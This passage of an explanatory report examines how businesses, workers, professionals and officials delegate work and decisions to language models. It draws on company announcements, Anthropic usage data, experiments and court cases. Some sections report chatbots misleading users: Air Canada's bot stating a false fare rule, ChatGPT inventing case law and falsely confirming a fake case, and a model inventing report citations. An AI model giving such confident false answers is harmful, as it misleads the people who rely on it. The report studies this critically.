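Satisfaction surveys have weaknesses. At Alibaba, customers rated only about 15 percent of chats. Comparing a chatbot's score with the staff's can also mislead, because the two handle different problems. Alibaba's customers talk to a chatbot first and can reach a person if it doesn't resolve the issue, so the staff get harder problems and probably more annoyed customers. A chatbot could match the staff's score even if the staff would have handled its questions better. A fair test would randomly assign customers to a chatbot or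 a person. In the Alibaba trial, people answered the customers in both groups, so it did not make this comparison.

### Klarna

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its new chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The announcement, carried in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, also claimed that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human staff, that they resolved their requests in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 percent. The fall in repeat enquiries is the best evidence among these claims that the chatbot solved problems, but Klarna measured it itself, and repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up.

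Klarna's figures suggest that many of these chats were simple. If 700 full-time employees each worked 160 hours a month, they could spend only about three minutes on each of 2.3 million chats, unless they handled several at once. At the same speed, the remaining third of the chats would have needed about 350 people. Yet more than a year later, Klarna still relied on a few thousand outsourced support workers, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg interview. Some of these workers may have answered phone calls and emails, but the large gap between 350 and a few thousand suggests that people still did most of the difficult work.

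Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, had a similar impression when he tested the chatbot in 2024. He found that it recited Klarna's documents without inventing anything and soon passed him on to a person (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He called it a filter in front of customer support.

In the May 2025 Bloomberg interview, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had fallen as a result. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. The change was small, though headlines presented it as a retreat from AI. The Star reports that a pilot had started with two workers, who chose their own hours and worked remotely, and that Klarna hoped eventually to replace its outsourced staff with people like them. This would mainly change which people answered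 customers, and might not take any chats away from the chatbot. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and would not replace employees who left, apart from hiring the freelance support workers.

Siemiatkowski has continued to plan for a smaller Klarna. In May 2025 he expected its workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. In February 2026 it was still about 3,000, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, and he now expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, largely because of AI. He thought the jobs most likely to survive were those depending on personal relationships with retailers and business partners. These forecasts cover Klarna's own employees, not its outsourced support workers.

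### Salesforce and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service and uses them for its own support. In July 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told Fortune (2025) that the agents and human staff had each handled about a million conversations, and that support costs had fallen by 17 percent. By early September, each had handled 1.5 million. Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, quotes Benioff as saying he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and customers were almost equally satisfied with AI agents and people.

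Salesforce has a commercial interest in these results because they advertise its product. Benioff's figures also don't show how many people lost their jobs, since some may have left by choice or moved to other departments. A 17 percent saving seems small for a 44 percent drop in staff. Perhaps much of the drop came after July, or the AI agents were expensive to run.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced job cuts because of a voice bot, then reversed its decision within weeks. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the new bot on its customer enquiries line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.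 According to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, the union took the bank to the workplace tribunal in August because the bank wasn't being open about call volumes.

News broke on 21 August that the bank had withdrawn the 45 job cuts. It admitted that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The bank apologised to the workers and let them choose whether to keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave.

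Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose staff answered 50,000 calls a week before the bot and 55,000 afterwards, but would have answered 57,000 without it. The bot would have saved them 2,000 calls a week, even though they answered 5,000 more than before. The bank may have misjudged how many staff it would need, even if the bot worked as intended. The bot may not have used a language model, but a company could make the same mistake with one that did.

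Fear of falling behind competitors may lead companies to invest in technology before they clearly understand its benefits. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, cited by Ivanova, 64 percent said the risk of falling behind had driven them to do this with some technologies. The survey asked about investment, not about replacing staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to push organisations towards AI.

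### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong?

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake. Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the family, but they must apply before the trip. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about these fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

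Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund within the week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline still didn't refund the difference. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The tribunal's reasoning would still apply to a language model.

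Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on a page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

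Moffatt got this money at least 15 months after the chat, and only after saving a screenshot and bringing a case without a lawyer. Any other customer who received the same advice and accepted the airline's refusal would have borne the cost. The chat would probably have counted as a success, because the customer left with a clear answer and no reason to doubt it. Moffatt also phoned the airline on the day of the chat to ask about the size of the discount, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule.

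Such rulings give companies a reason to limit what their chatbots may say. A chatbot that only repeats approved documents, as Orosz described Klarna's, is less likely to invent a policy. But it is also less able to help customers whose problems the documents don't cover, so more of these customers will need a person.

### Which requests went back to people?

Klarna promised customers that they could speak to a person if they asked, but kept the chatbot for routine questions. The Commonwealth Bank kept its staff because it had misjudged how many it needed, and it did not identify any kind of call that the bot handled badly. McDonald's went further and took back a whole task when it ended a three-year trial of automated ordering at its drive-throughs. Ivanova reports that during the trial the system gave one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets.

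These companies could change course because they still had people to do the work. The bank's staff had not yet left, Klarna had thousands of outsourced workers, and McDonald's still employed people at its restaurants. Salesforce would find it harder to change course if its AI agents became unreliable, because it would have to cover half its support conversations with about 4,000 fewer people than before.

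## Do users hand over whole tasks, or work alongside the model?

People who chat with Claude hand over a whole task in somewhat less than half of conversations, and this share has not risen steadily since early 2025. People who use Anthropic's coding agent delegate more, even for the same task. This evidence comes from records of real use rather than users' memories or a chief executive's account of a chatbot. But a language model classifies the conversations, and researchers see only the totals.

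### How Claude classifies conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), the company's tool for studying conversations. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open questions, such as what the user is working on, it groups similar answers, and Claude describes each group. The tool drops groups that contain too few people. This protects users' privacy, but researchers can't look up the conversations behind a surprising result.

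A badly worded question can produce a false finding that is hard to detect. When asked about a user's attitude to running, Claude may answer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. If Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one in harmless conversations too. It also tends to exaggerate, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice".

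When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. That test covered only topics. Judging who was in charge of the work is harder than naming its topic, so the error rate for the figures below could be much higher.

Outside researchers have also objected that AI companies publish only the data they choose. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the computer scientist Anka Reuel says in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anthropic has partly addressed this objection. In a pilot described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside groups each used about 250,000 conversations to study their own questions. Anthropic had no say in their conclusions and published the aggregate data. But it ran the analysis tool itself, and the groups never saw the conversations.

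### Automation and augmentation in chat

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025, sorts conversations on the chatbot website Claude.ai into five types. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define them as follows:

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task, with little further discussion | Automation |
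| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Develops the work together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

These groups don't separate delegated tasks from delegated decisions. Someone who has Claude translate a letter, then checks every line, has automated the translation but kept the decision about what to send. If someone asks Claude to explain two pension plans and then picks the one its answer seems to favour, the conversation would probably count as learning, even if that answer settled the choice.

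A small change in an exchange can also move it from one group to the other. If a user has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone, that is a feedback loop, which counts as automation. If the user also suggested some wording, it might count as task iteration, which is augmentation.

The table shows how the balance has changed. A few percent of conversations fit neither group.

| Date of conversations | Automation | Augmentation | Directive conversations alone |
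|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |
| February 2026 | – | 53% | – |

The figures up to November 2025 come from Appel and colleagues and from Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026). The February 2026 figure comes from the trade news site PPC Land.

Automation overtook augmentation for the first time in August 2025, but probably only because Anthropic had started classifying conversations with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. When Anthropic classified the August conversations again with the previous model, automation fell from 49 percent to 45, which would probably have left augmentation ahead at about 51 percent. Appel and colleagues suggested that automation had gained because Claude had become better at producing what users wanted on the first attempt, or because users had grown more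 confident about delegating.

Directive conversations rose significantly with either classifier and across a wide range of occupations, so users probably delegated more that summer. The size of the change is less certain, because a new classifier moved the figure by 4 points, as much as automation fell between August and November and as much as it rose overall from January to November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, encouraged users to collaborate more in the autumn.

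### Why the chat figures can miss a rise in delegation

Some work has moved from Claude.ai to other ways of using Claude. Coding and related tasks fell from 40 percent of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34 percent in November. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Learning curves* that coding is moving from chat to more automated use through the API, where Claude Code accounts for a large share of the traffic.

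Suppose, for example, that people bring 100 jobs to a chatbot and hand over 45 of them whole. Later, 20 of the jobs, including 9 of those 45, move to an agent that does them all by itself. The chatbot is left with 80 jobs, of which people hand over 36. The automated share in chat is still 45 percent, but across both tools people now hand over 56 of the 100 jobs.

Which tasks move out of chat can also change the chat figure. Anthropic describes the coding that moved as mostly collaborative, so its loss should have made the remaining chats look more automated. Newer users may have offset this. Sign-ups increased around February 2026, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent of conversations between November and February, with more simple questions about things like sports results and the weather. Requests for information count as learning, which is a form of augmentation, so people who use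 Claude as a search engine raise the augmentation figure without collaborating on anything.

Claude.ai users gave Claude slightly more autonomy on average in February than in November, even though augmentation also rose slightly. Both can rise at once because a long collaborative conversation may still leave Claude many choices.

### Use by other software

Appel and colleagues classified 77 percent of API traffic in August 2025 as automation, compared with about half of chats. API traffic is more automated partly because there is often nobody present to discuss the answer. The figure doesn't show whether an employee checks the result afterwards.

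The 77 percent figure is out of date. Anthropic reports that automation in API traffic fell sharply by February 2026, which PPC Land attributes to a shift in how workflows are classified. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic's method labels these as separate tasks. A developer's single request for a finished program could therefore appear in the records as a long series of small exchanges. This makes the fall weak evidence that businesses delegated less work.

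Some of the API uses that grew bring the model closer to decisions about money. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of traffic for sales and outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled. The share for trading, which includes monitoring markets and proposing investments, also at least doubled. When a model proposes an investment, a trader still makes the decision, but if the trader approves every proposal, the model is in effect deciding.

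### How much Claude decides by itself

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, *Cadences*, compares Claude Code with chat and Cowork, an agent for work other than coding. A classifier scored each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy) based on how much Claude could decide on its own. Translations and calculations scored low because the request largely determines the answer, while apps, games and presentations scored high because Claude had to choose among many possible designs.

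Claude Code scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average. About two thirds of this gap (0.25 points) arose because people delegated the same tasks further in Claude Code, and the rest because they used it for different kinds of output. The gap between Claude Code and chat alone may be larger, since Anthropic counted Cowork together with chat.

A gap of 0.37 is small on a scale that spans four points, but working habits can still differ greatly. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. In chat, a writer might ask for an outline, reject the opening and correct a claim before the text is finished. A writer who gives a single prompt makes no corrections along the way, but may include detailed instructions in the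 prompt and edit the post afterwards.

Better models don't fully explain the difference. Claude Code users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 54 percent of sessions, compared with 10 percent in chat and Cowork. But among conversations that used the less capable Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that people who choose a coding agent to write a blog post are unusually willing to delegate.

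Users sometimes put more effort into directing the model when the work is more valuable. In work-related chat and Cowork conversations, users took 1.53 times as many turns on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third. Claude also wrote 1.34 times as much per turn.

### Who delegates more?

Experience with Claude does not seem to make people hand over more in chat. *Learning curves* reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to give directive instructions, and more likely to develop work together with Claude. Their conversations also succeeded about 3 percentage points more often when Anthropic compared similar tasks. But Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who had poor results may have stopped using it before six months. Experienced users may also use Claude Code for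 the tasks they want to hand over, and this comparison wouldn't count those.

Delegation also varies by country and gender. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with low use of Claude were more likely to hand over complete tasks, even after allowing for differences in the tasks. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their conversations and found that the automated share was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. Only 12 percent of the sample were women, and Claude users are not typical of the population, so the difference may not hold for people in general.

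### Comparing ChatGPT

OpenAI's research on ChatGPT uses different categories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found most interactions were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Claude users ask for similar things. In Anthropic's June data, the most common outputs of chat and Cowork were explanations (17 percent of conversations), documents and reports (15 percent), and guidance (11 percent).

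Chatterji and colleagues also divide messages into asking, doing and expressing. "Doing" means asking ChatGPT to produce something, so it is the closest of the three to delegation. But it includes both a single request for a finished email and one step in a long session of joint editing. Anthropic would classify the first as automation and the second as augmentation. "Asking" can also lead to delegation, if the user follows the answer without question. The two companies' figures therefore can't show whether ChatGPT users hand over more than Claude users do.

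### Who directs the work when more is at stake?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much people entrust to Claude and how closely they stay involved, using 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. It excludes Claude Code and Cowork. The researchers' group, the SALT Lab at Stanford University, was one of the three in Anthropic's pilot.

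Claude sorted tasks into four levels according to how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it could do:

| Level | Example | Share of conversations with a task |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | Draft of a team presentation | 24% |
| Consequential | Carefully worded email to a client | 44% |
| High stakes | Contract with legal liability | 12% |

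So 56 percent of these tasks were at least consequential. Anthropic summarizes this as over half of Claude conversations, but 34 percent of conversations had no task to assess, so the share of all conversations is about 37 percent. "Consequential" is also a broad label. In one example from Shao and colleagues, it covers a school presentation on the Rohingya crisis, partly because the presentation could affect the student's marks. High-stakes tasks, a more serious category, made up about 24 percent of conversations on legal and financial guidance.

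Claude classified 72 percent of conversations as led by the human with the AI assisting, and 18 percent as handled by the AI alone or with minimal human input. Claude worked this independently in 59 percent of conversations about creating presentations and 53 percent of those about converting documents, but in only 5 percent of those about personal medical guidance.

The medical guidance figure shows a problem with the measure. Claude's instructions defined a human-led conversation as one where the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A patient has to describe his symptoms, so the conversation could count as human-led even if he did whatever Claude suggested. The 72 percent shows that people usually took part in the work, but they may have made the final decision less often.

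Shao and colleagues also did only limited checks of Claude's labels. For each question, they compared Claude's answers with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The answers initially agreed 56 percent of the time, and the researchers reworded the questions until the answers matched on all ten. Rewording a question to fit ten conversations doesn't show that it works on others. Even if Claude answered correctly on ten new conversations, its error rate could still be about one in four. Anthropic also found that some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations, which contain less casual and creative use.

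What users did with Claude's output is better evidence of their involvement. At every level of stakes, they most often adapted it substantially to their own needs. They also seem to take more care when more depends on the result. The share who used the output without changes or further questions fell from 21 percent for ephemeral tasks to 13 percent for high-stakes ones, while the average conversation grew from 6.5 to 12.4 turns.

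This pattern weakens for high-stakes tasks. Users adapted the output in 60 percent of conversations about consequential tasks but 52 percent of those about high-stakes tasks, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 percent. Shao and colleagues suggest that users may be examining the output closely before they rely on it, or that human oversight may be weakest where it matters most. For example, someone who asks Claude to explain a clause in a contract might be checking Claude's work, or might not know enough to challenge it. The data cover only the chat, so they can't show whether a lawyer read the contract before the user signed it.

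About half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and users actively tried to resolve it in 79 percent of those. When they challenged Claude's reasoning, Claude rated the outcome productive 81.5 percent of the time. These figures are encouraging for problems noticed during the conversation, but the classifier may detect no friction when a user accepts a wrong answer and leaves satisfied.

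## Do managers, professionals and officials let models decide?

Managers mostly report using language models to gather information, draft text and suggest ideas. In some polls, many say they let a model decide, but these polls are unreliable. Experiments give better reason for concern, because people who consulted a model usually accepted its answer even when it was wrong.

Suppose a manager has to promote one of six employees. She might have a model summarise their performance reviews, ask it to recommend somebody, or simply promote the person it names. She plainly delegates the decision only in the last case, but even a summary can determine her choice if it leaves out a project that would have changed her mind.

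### What managers say they do

The best surveys measure how often people use AI and for what, but not whether its answers determined any decisions. Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026. In organisations that provide AI tools, 67 percent of leaders used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 52 percent of managers and 46 percent of non-managers, according to Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026). By August, 32 percent of all employees used AI at least a few times a week and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an earlier Gallup survey, about four in ten employees who used AI said they used it to consolidate information, generate ideas or learn new things, according to HR Dive. Consolidating information and learning new things are closer to research than to making a decision.

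More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI in a typical week, and chief executives were more likely to do so than finance chiefs. The executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, which is enough time to consult a chatbot about a decision such as an acquisition, but too little to have it run the company.

Two polls by companies that serve job seekers report far more delegation. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* covers 1,342 American managers in 2025. Six in ten said they relied on AI for decisions about their staff, and 20 percent said they let it decide without human input "all of the time" or "often", as quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025). The most alarming percentages apply to only some of these managers. According to HR Dive,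 six in ten used AI at work, and 94 percent of those used it for decisions about staff. If 64 percent of the managers who used it for staff decisions did so when deciding whom to dismiss, that was about 36 percent of all the managers polled.

*3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a July 2026 ResumeTemplates.com poll of 1,000 managers at larger companies, all of whom already used AI. Two in five said they had let AI make a layoff decision with no human review, and 17 percent said they did so often or all the time. The 17 percent figure is hard to believe, because it implies that at least that many managers make layoffs often.

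Such polls may also include people who are not managers. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80 percent of respondents in research they cite. Their own American and British surveys do not pay participants, and recruiters telephone them to confirm their jobs. The two polls show that some managers probably delegate decisions about staff, but the percentages are weak evidence of how many do.

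### Consultants with a misleading adviser

Professionals can do worse with a model's help when they can't tell which tasks it is good at. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The study first circulated in 2023 and used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so its results are now a historical baseline. Each consultant first did a task without AI, then was randomly assigned to do a similar one with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on how to use it. Their performance could affect their bonuses.

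About half the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more of the steps than those without it and worked 25.1 percent faster. Human graders scored their answers about a third higher. Consultants who had done worse in the first task gained the most.

The other consultants advised an imaginary chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but the interview notes included details that changed the answer. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and data.

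| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Average coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often, but their recommendations were more coherent on average, so a client who judged the advice by how well it read might have preferred theirs.

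McGlauflin (2023) reports that BCG's researchers thought the training had made people overconfident. This is plausible, but the gap between the two GPT-4 groups may be due to chance. By a simple test, if training made no difference, groups of this size would still differ by at least this much about 8 percent of the time.

BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* reports that people did best on the creative task when they did not try to edit GPT-4's output, whereas many took its misleading output on the business problem at face value. Both tasks resembled the consultants' normal work, but trusting the model helped with the first and hurt with the second. The researchers deliberately chose a business problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment can't show how often consultants meet such problems. A newer model might solve this one.

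### Executives forecasting a share price

In a 2025 experiment published in the *Harvard Business Review*, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price and forecast what it would be in a month. They then either consulted ChatGPT individually or discussed the question in small groups without it, and forecast again. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts turned out to be less accurate than its first, while the discussion group's were more accurate.

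ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, while people in the discussion group became less likely to. The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but they are an indirect measure, since someone may copy "$142.50" from a chatbot without being any surer of the forecast.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it looks, because everyone forecast the same share over the same month. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply, the optimists would have been more accurate, though ChatGPT's advice would have been no better. The version they used also lacked live market data. The change in forecasts is more informative than their accuracy, because it shows that a short consultation with ChatGPT shifted experienced people's forecasts in a different direction than a talk with colleagues did.

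On another business forecast, models did better than managers. The University of Michigan paper *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a test in which models and people predicted which of two ventures would raise more money. The most accurate people were right in about three of five comparisons, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in nearly four of five. Combining human and model judgements produced worse forecasts than the model made alone. A manager who overruled Gemini in this test would usually have been wrong, so accepting a model's recommendation isn't always careless.

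### How often people adopt a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured more directly whether people accept bad advice, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people at a university laboratory each answered seven puzzles. About two thirds could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation each time.

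People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Counting the puzzles where they didn't consult it, people with a chatbot solved 71 percent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 percent when it was set to answer wrongly.

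Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with little scrutiny. But the 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often come up with the same wrong answer on their own. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. This matters for delegation because a person who feels sure of an answer has little reason to ask a colleague to check it.

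The other two experiments changed the working conditions. In one, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate overall but did not clearly change how well they distinguished good advice from bad. In the other, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3 percent of them, compared with 20 percent among people without these incentives. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they were better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

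People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Managers and lawyers may therefore do better than this sample, particularly in their own field. But they may do worse, because they seldom learn within seconds that a decision was wrong. The experiments can't settle this, because none tested professionals at work or used a model from 2026.

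### Invented sources in professional work

Errors in a Deloitte Australia report got past both the firm and its client, the country's employment department. The department had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, which reviewed a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published it in 2025, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay part of the fee. It disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

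That defence is only partly reassuring, because neither the firm nor the department had checked the references properly. The consultants may have reached sound conclusions by themselves and used the model for supporting references, but a reader can't tell whether they did or whether the evidence never supported the conclusions.

Courts have seen many similar errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. In an English case, *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank* (2025), 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools. The High Court referred him to his regulator and warned that lawyers who file false material could face contempt proceedings.

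By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions involving invented material. Many concern people who represented themselves. The database omits inventions that no judge or opponent noticed and does not show what fraction of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

Judges' staff have made the same mistake. In 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that an intern in one office had used ChatGPT and a clerk in the other had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. An invented case is riskier in a judge's order than in a lawyer's brief, which a judge still has to review, because the order takes effect unless somebody challenges it.

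### Officials who consult chatbots

Several public officials have said they consult chatbots, usually for background or a second opinion. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat to ask what others had done and whether to consider the opposite view. *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant.

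These officials asked chatbots for advice but kept the authority to decide. Kristersson could ignore a chatbot's advice as he could an adviser's, although voters can't see how often he did. Kyle's records show his questions and the replies, but not what he did with the replies.

Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, which makes their use of models easier to examine. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He described the exchange in a separate opinion and suggested that models might help courts establish the ordinary meaning of words. In Colombia, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla included ChatGPT's answers in a 2023 ruling on whether an autistic child should have to pay fees for therapy. The country's Constitutional Court later found that he had not handed over his role as judge, because he had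 used ChatGPT after reaching and justifying his decision.

Legislators can let a model write a law and still vote on it themselves. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed only after the vote that ChatGPT had written the text. His colleagues could have rejected or amended it, but they did not know that a model had written it and that only Rosário had reviewed it before them.

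In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders. His announcement is evidence of intent, but it does not establish that Diella has awarded a contract without an official's approval.

### How often do people overrule a model?

A low rate of overruling doesn't prove that people have stopped checking, because a good model seldom needs correcting. To judge the checking, one has to know how often people reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. Shaw and Nave's first experiment provides both figures. People rejected 7.3 percent of correct answers and 20.2 percent of wrong ones. The table applies these rates to a model that is right 95 times in 100, assuming that people would behave in the same way:

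| Model's answers | Accepted | Overruled |
|---|---|---|
| 95 correct | 88 | 7 |
| 5 wrong | 4 | 1 |

People would overrule eight answers, seven of them correct, and end up with at least 11 errors, compared with five if they had accepted everything. At these rates, overruling would reduce errors only if the model was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. This is one way that human judgement could make a good model's results worse, as it did in the venture forecasts. But the example treats all errors as equal, and catching one mistake that would have ruined the company may outweigh wrongly overruling seven correct answers.

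None of the surveys of managers gives comparable rates for decisions at work. The records of consequential tasks on Claude can't provide them either, because they don't cover what happened after the chat.

An employer could check whether managers are right to follow a model by saving its recommendation, the manager's decision and the eventual result. This would work fairly well for sales forecasts, which turn out right or wrong, but less well for promotions, because the employer never sees how the rejected candidate would have done.

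## Are firms replacing staff with language models?

American employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, but few showed that a language model was already doing the work. Employment records suggest that firms are mostly keeping their existing staff but hiring fewer young people for jobs in which a model can do much of the work.

### What employers announce

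The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The firm adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. AI has been one of its categories since 2023. The 2025 figure below comes from the firm's *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), and the 2024 figure comes from Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site. The 2023 figure is the firm's running total minus the figures for 2024 and 2025.

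| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,247 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

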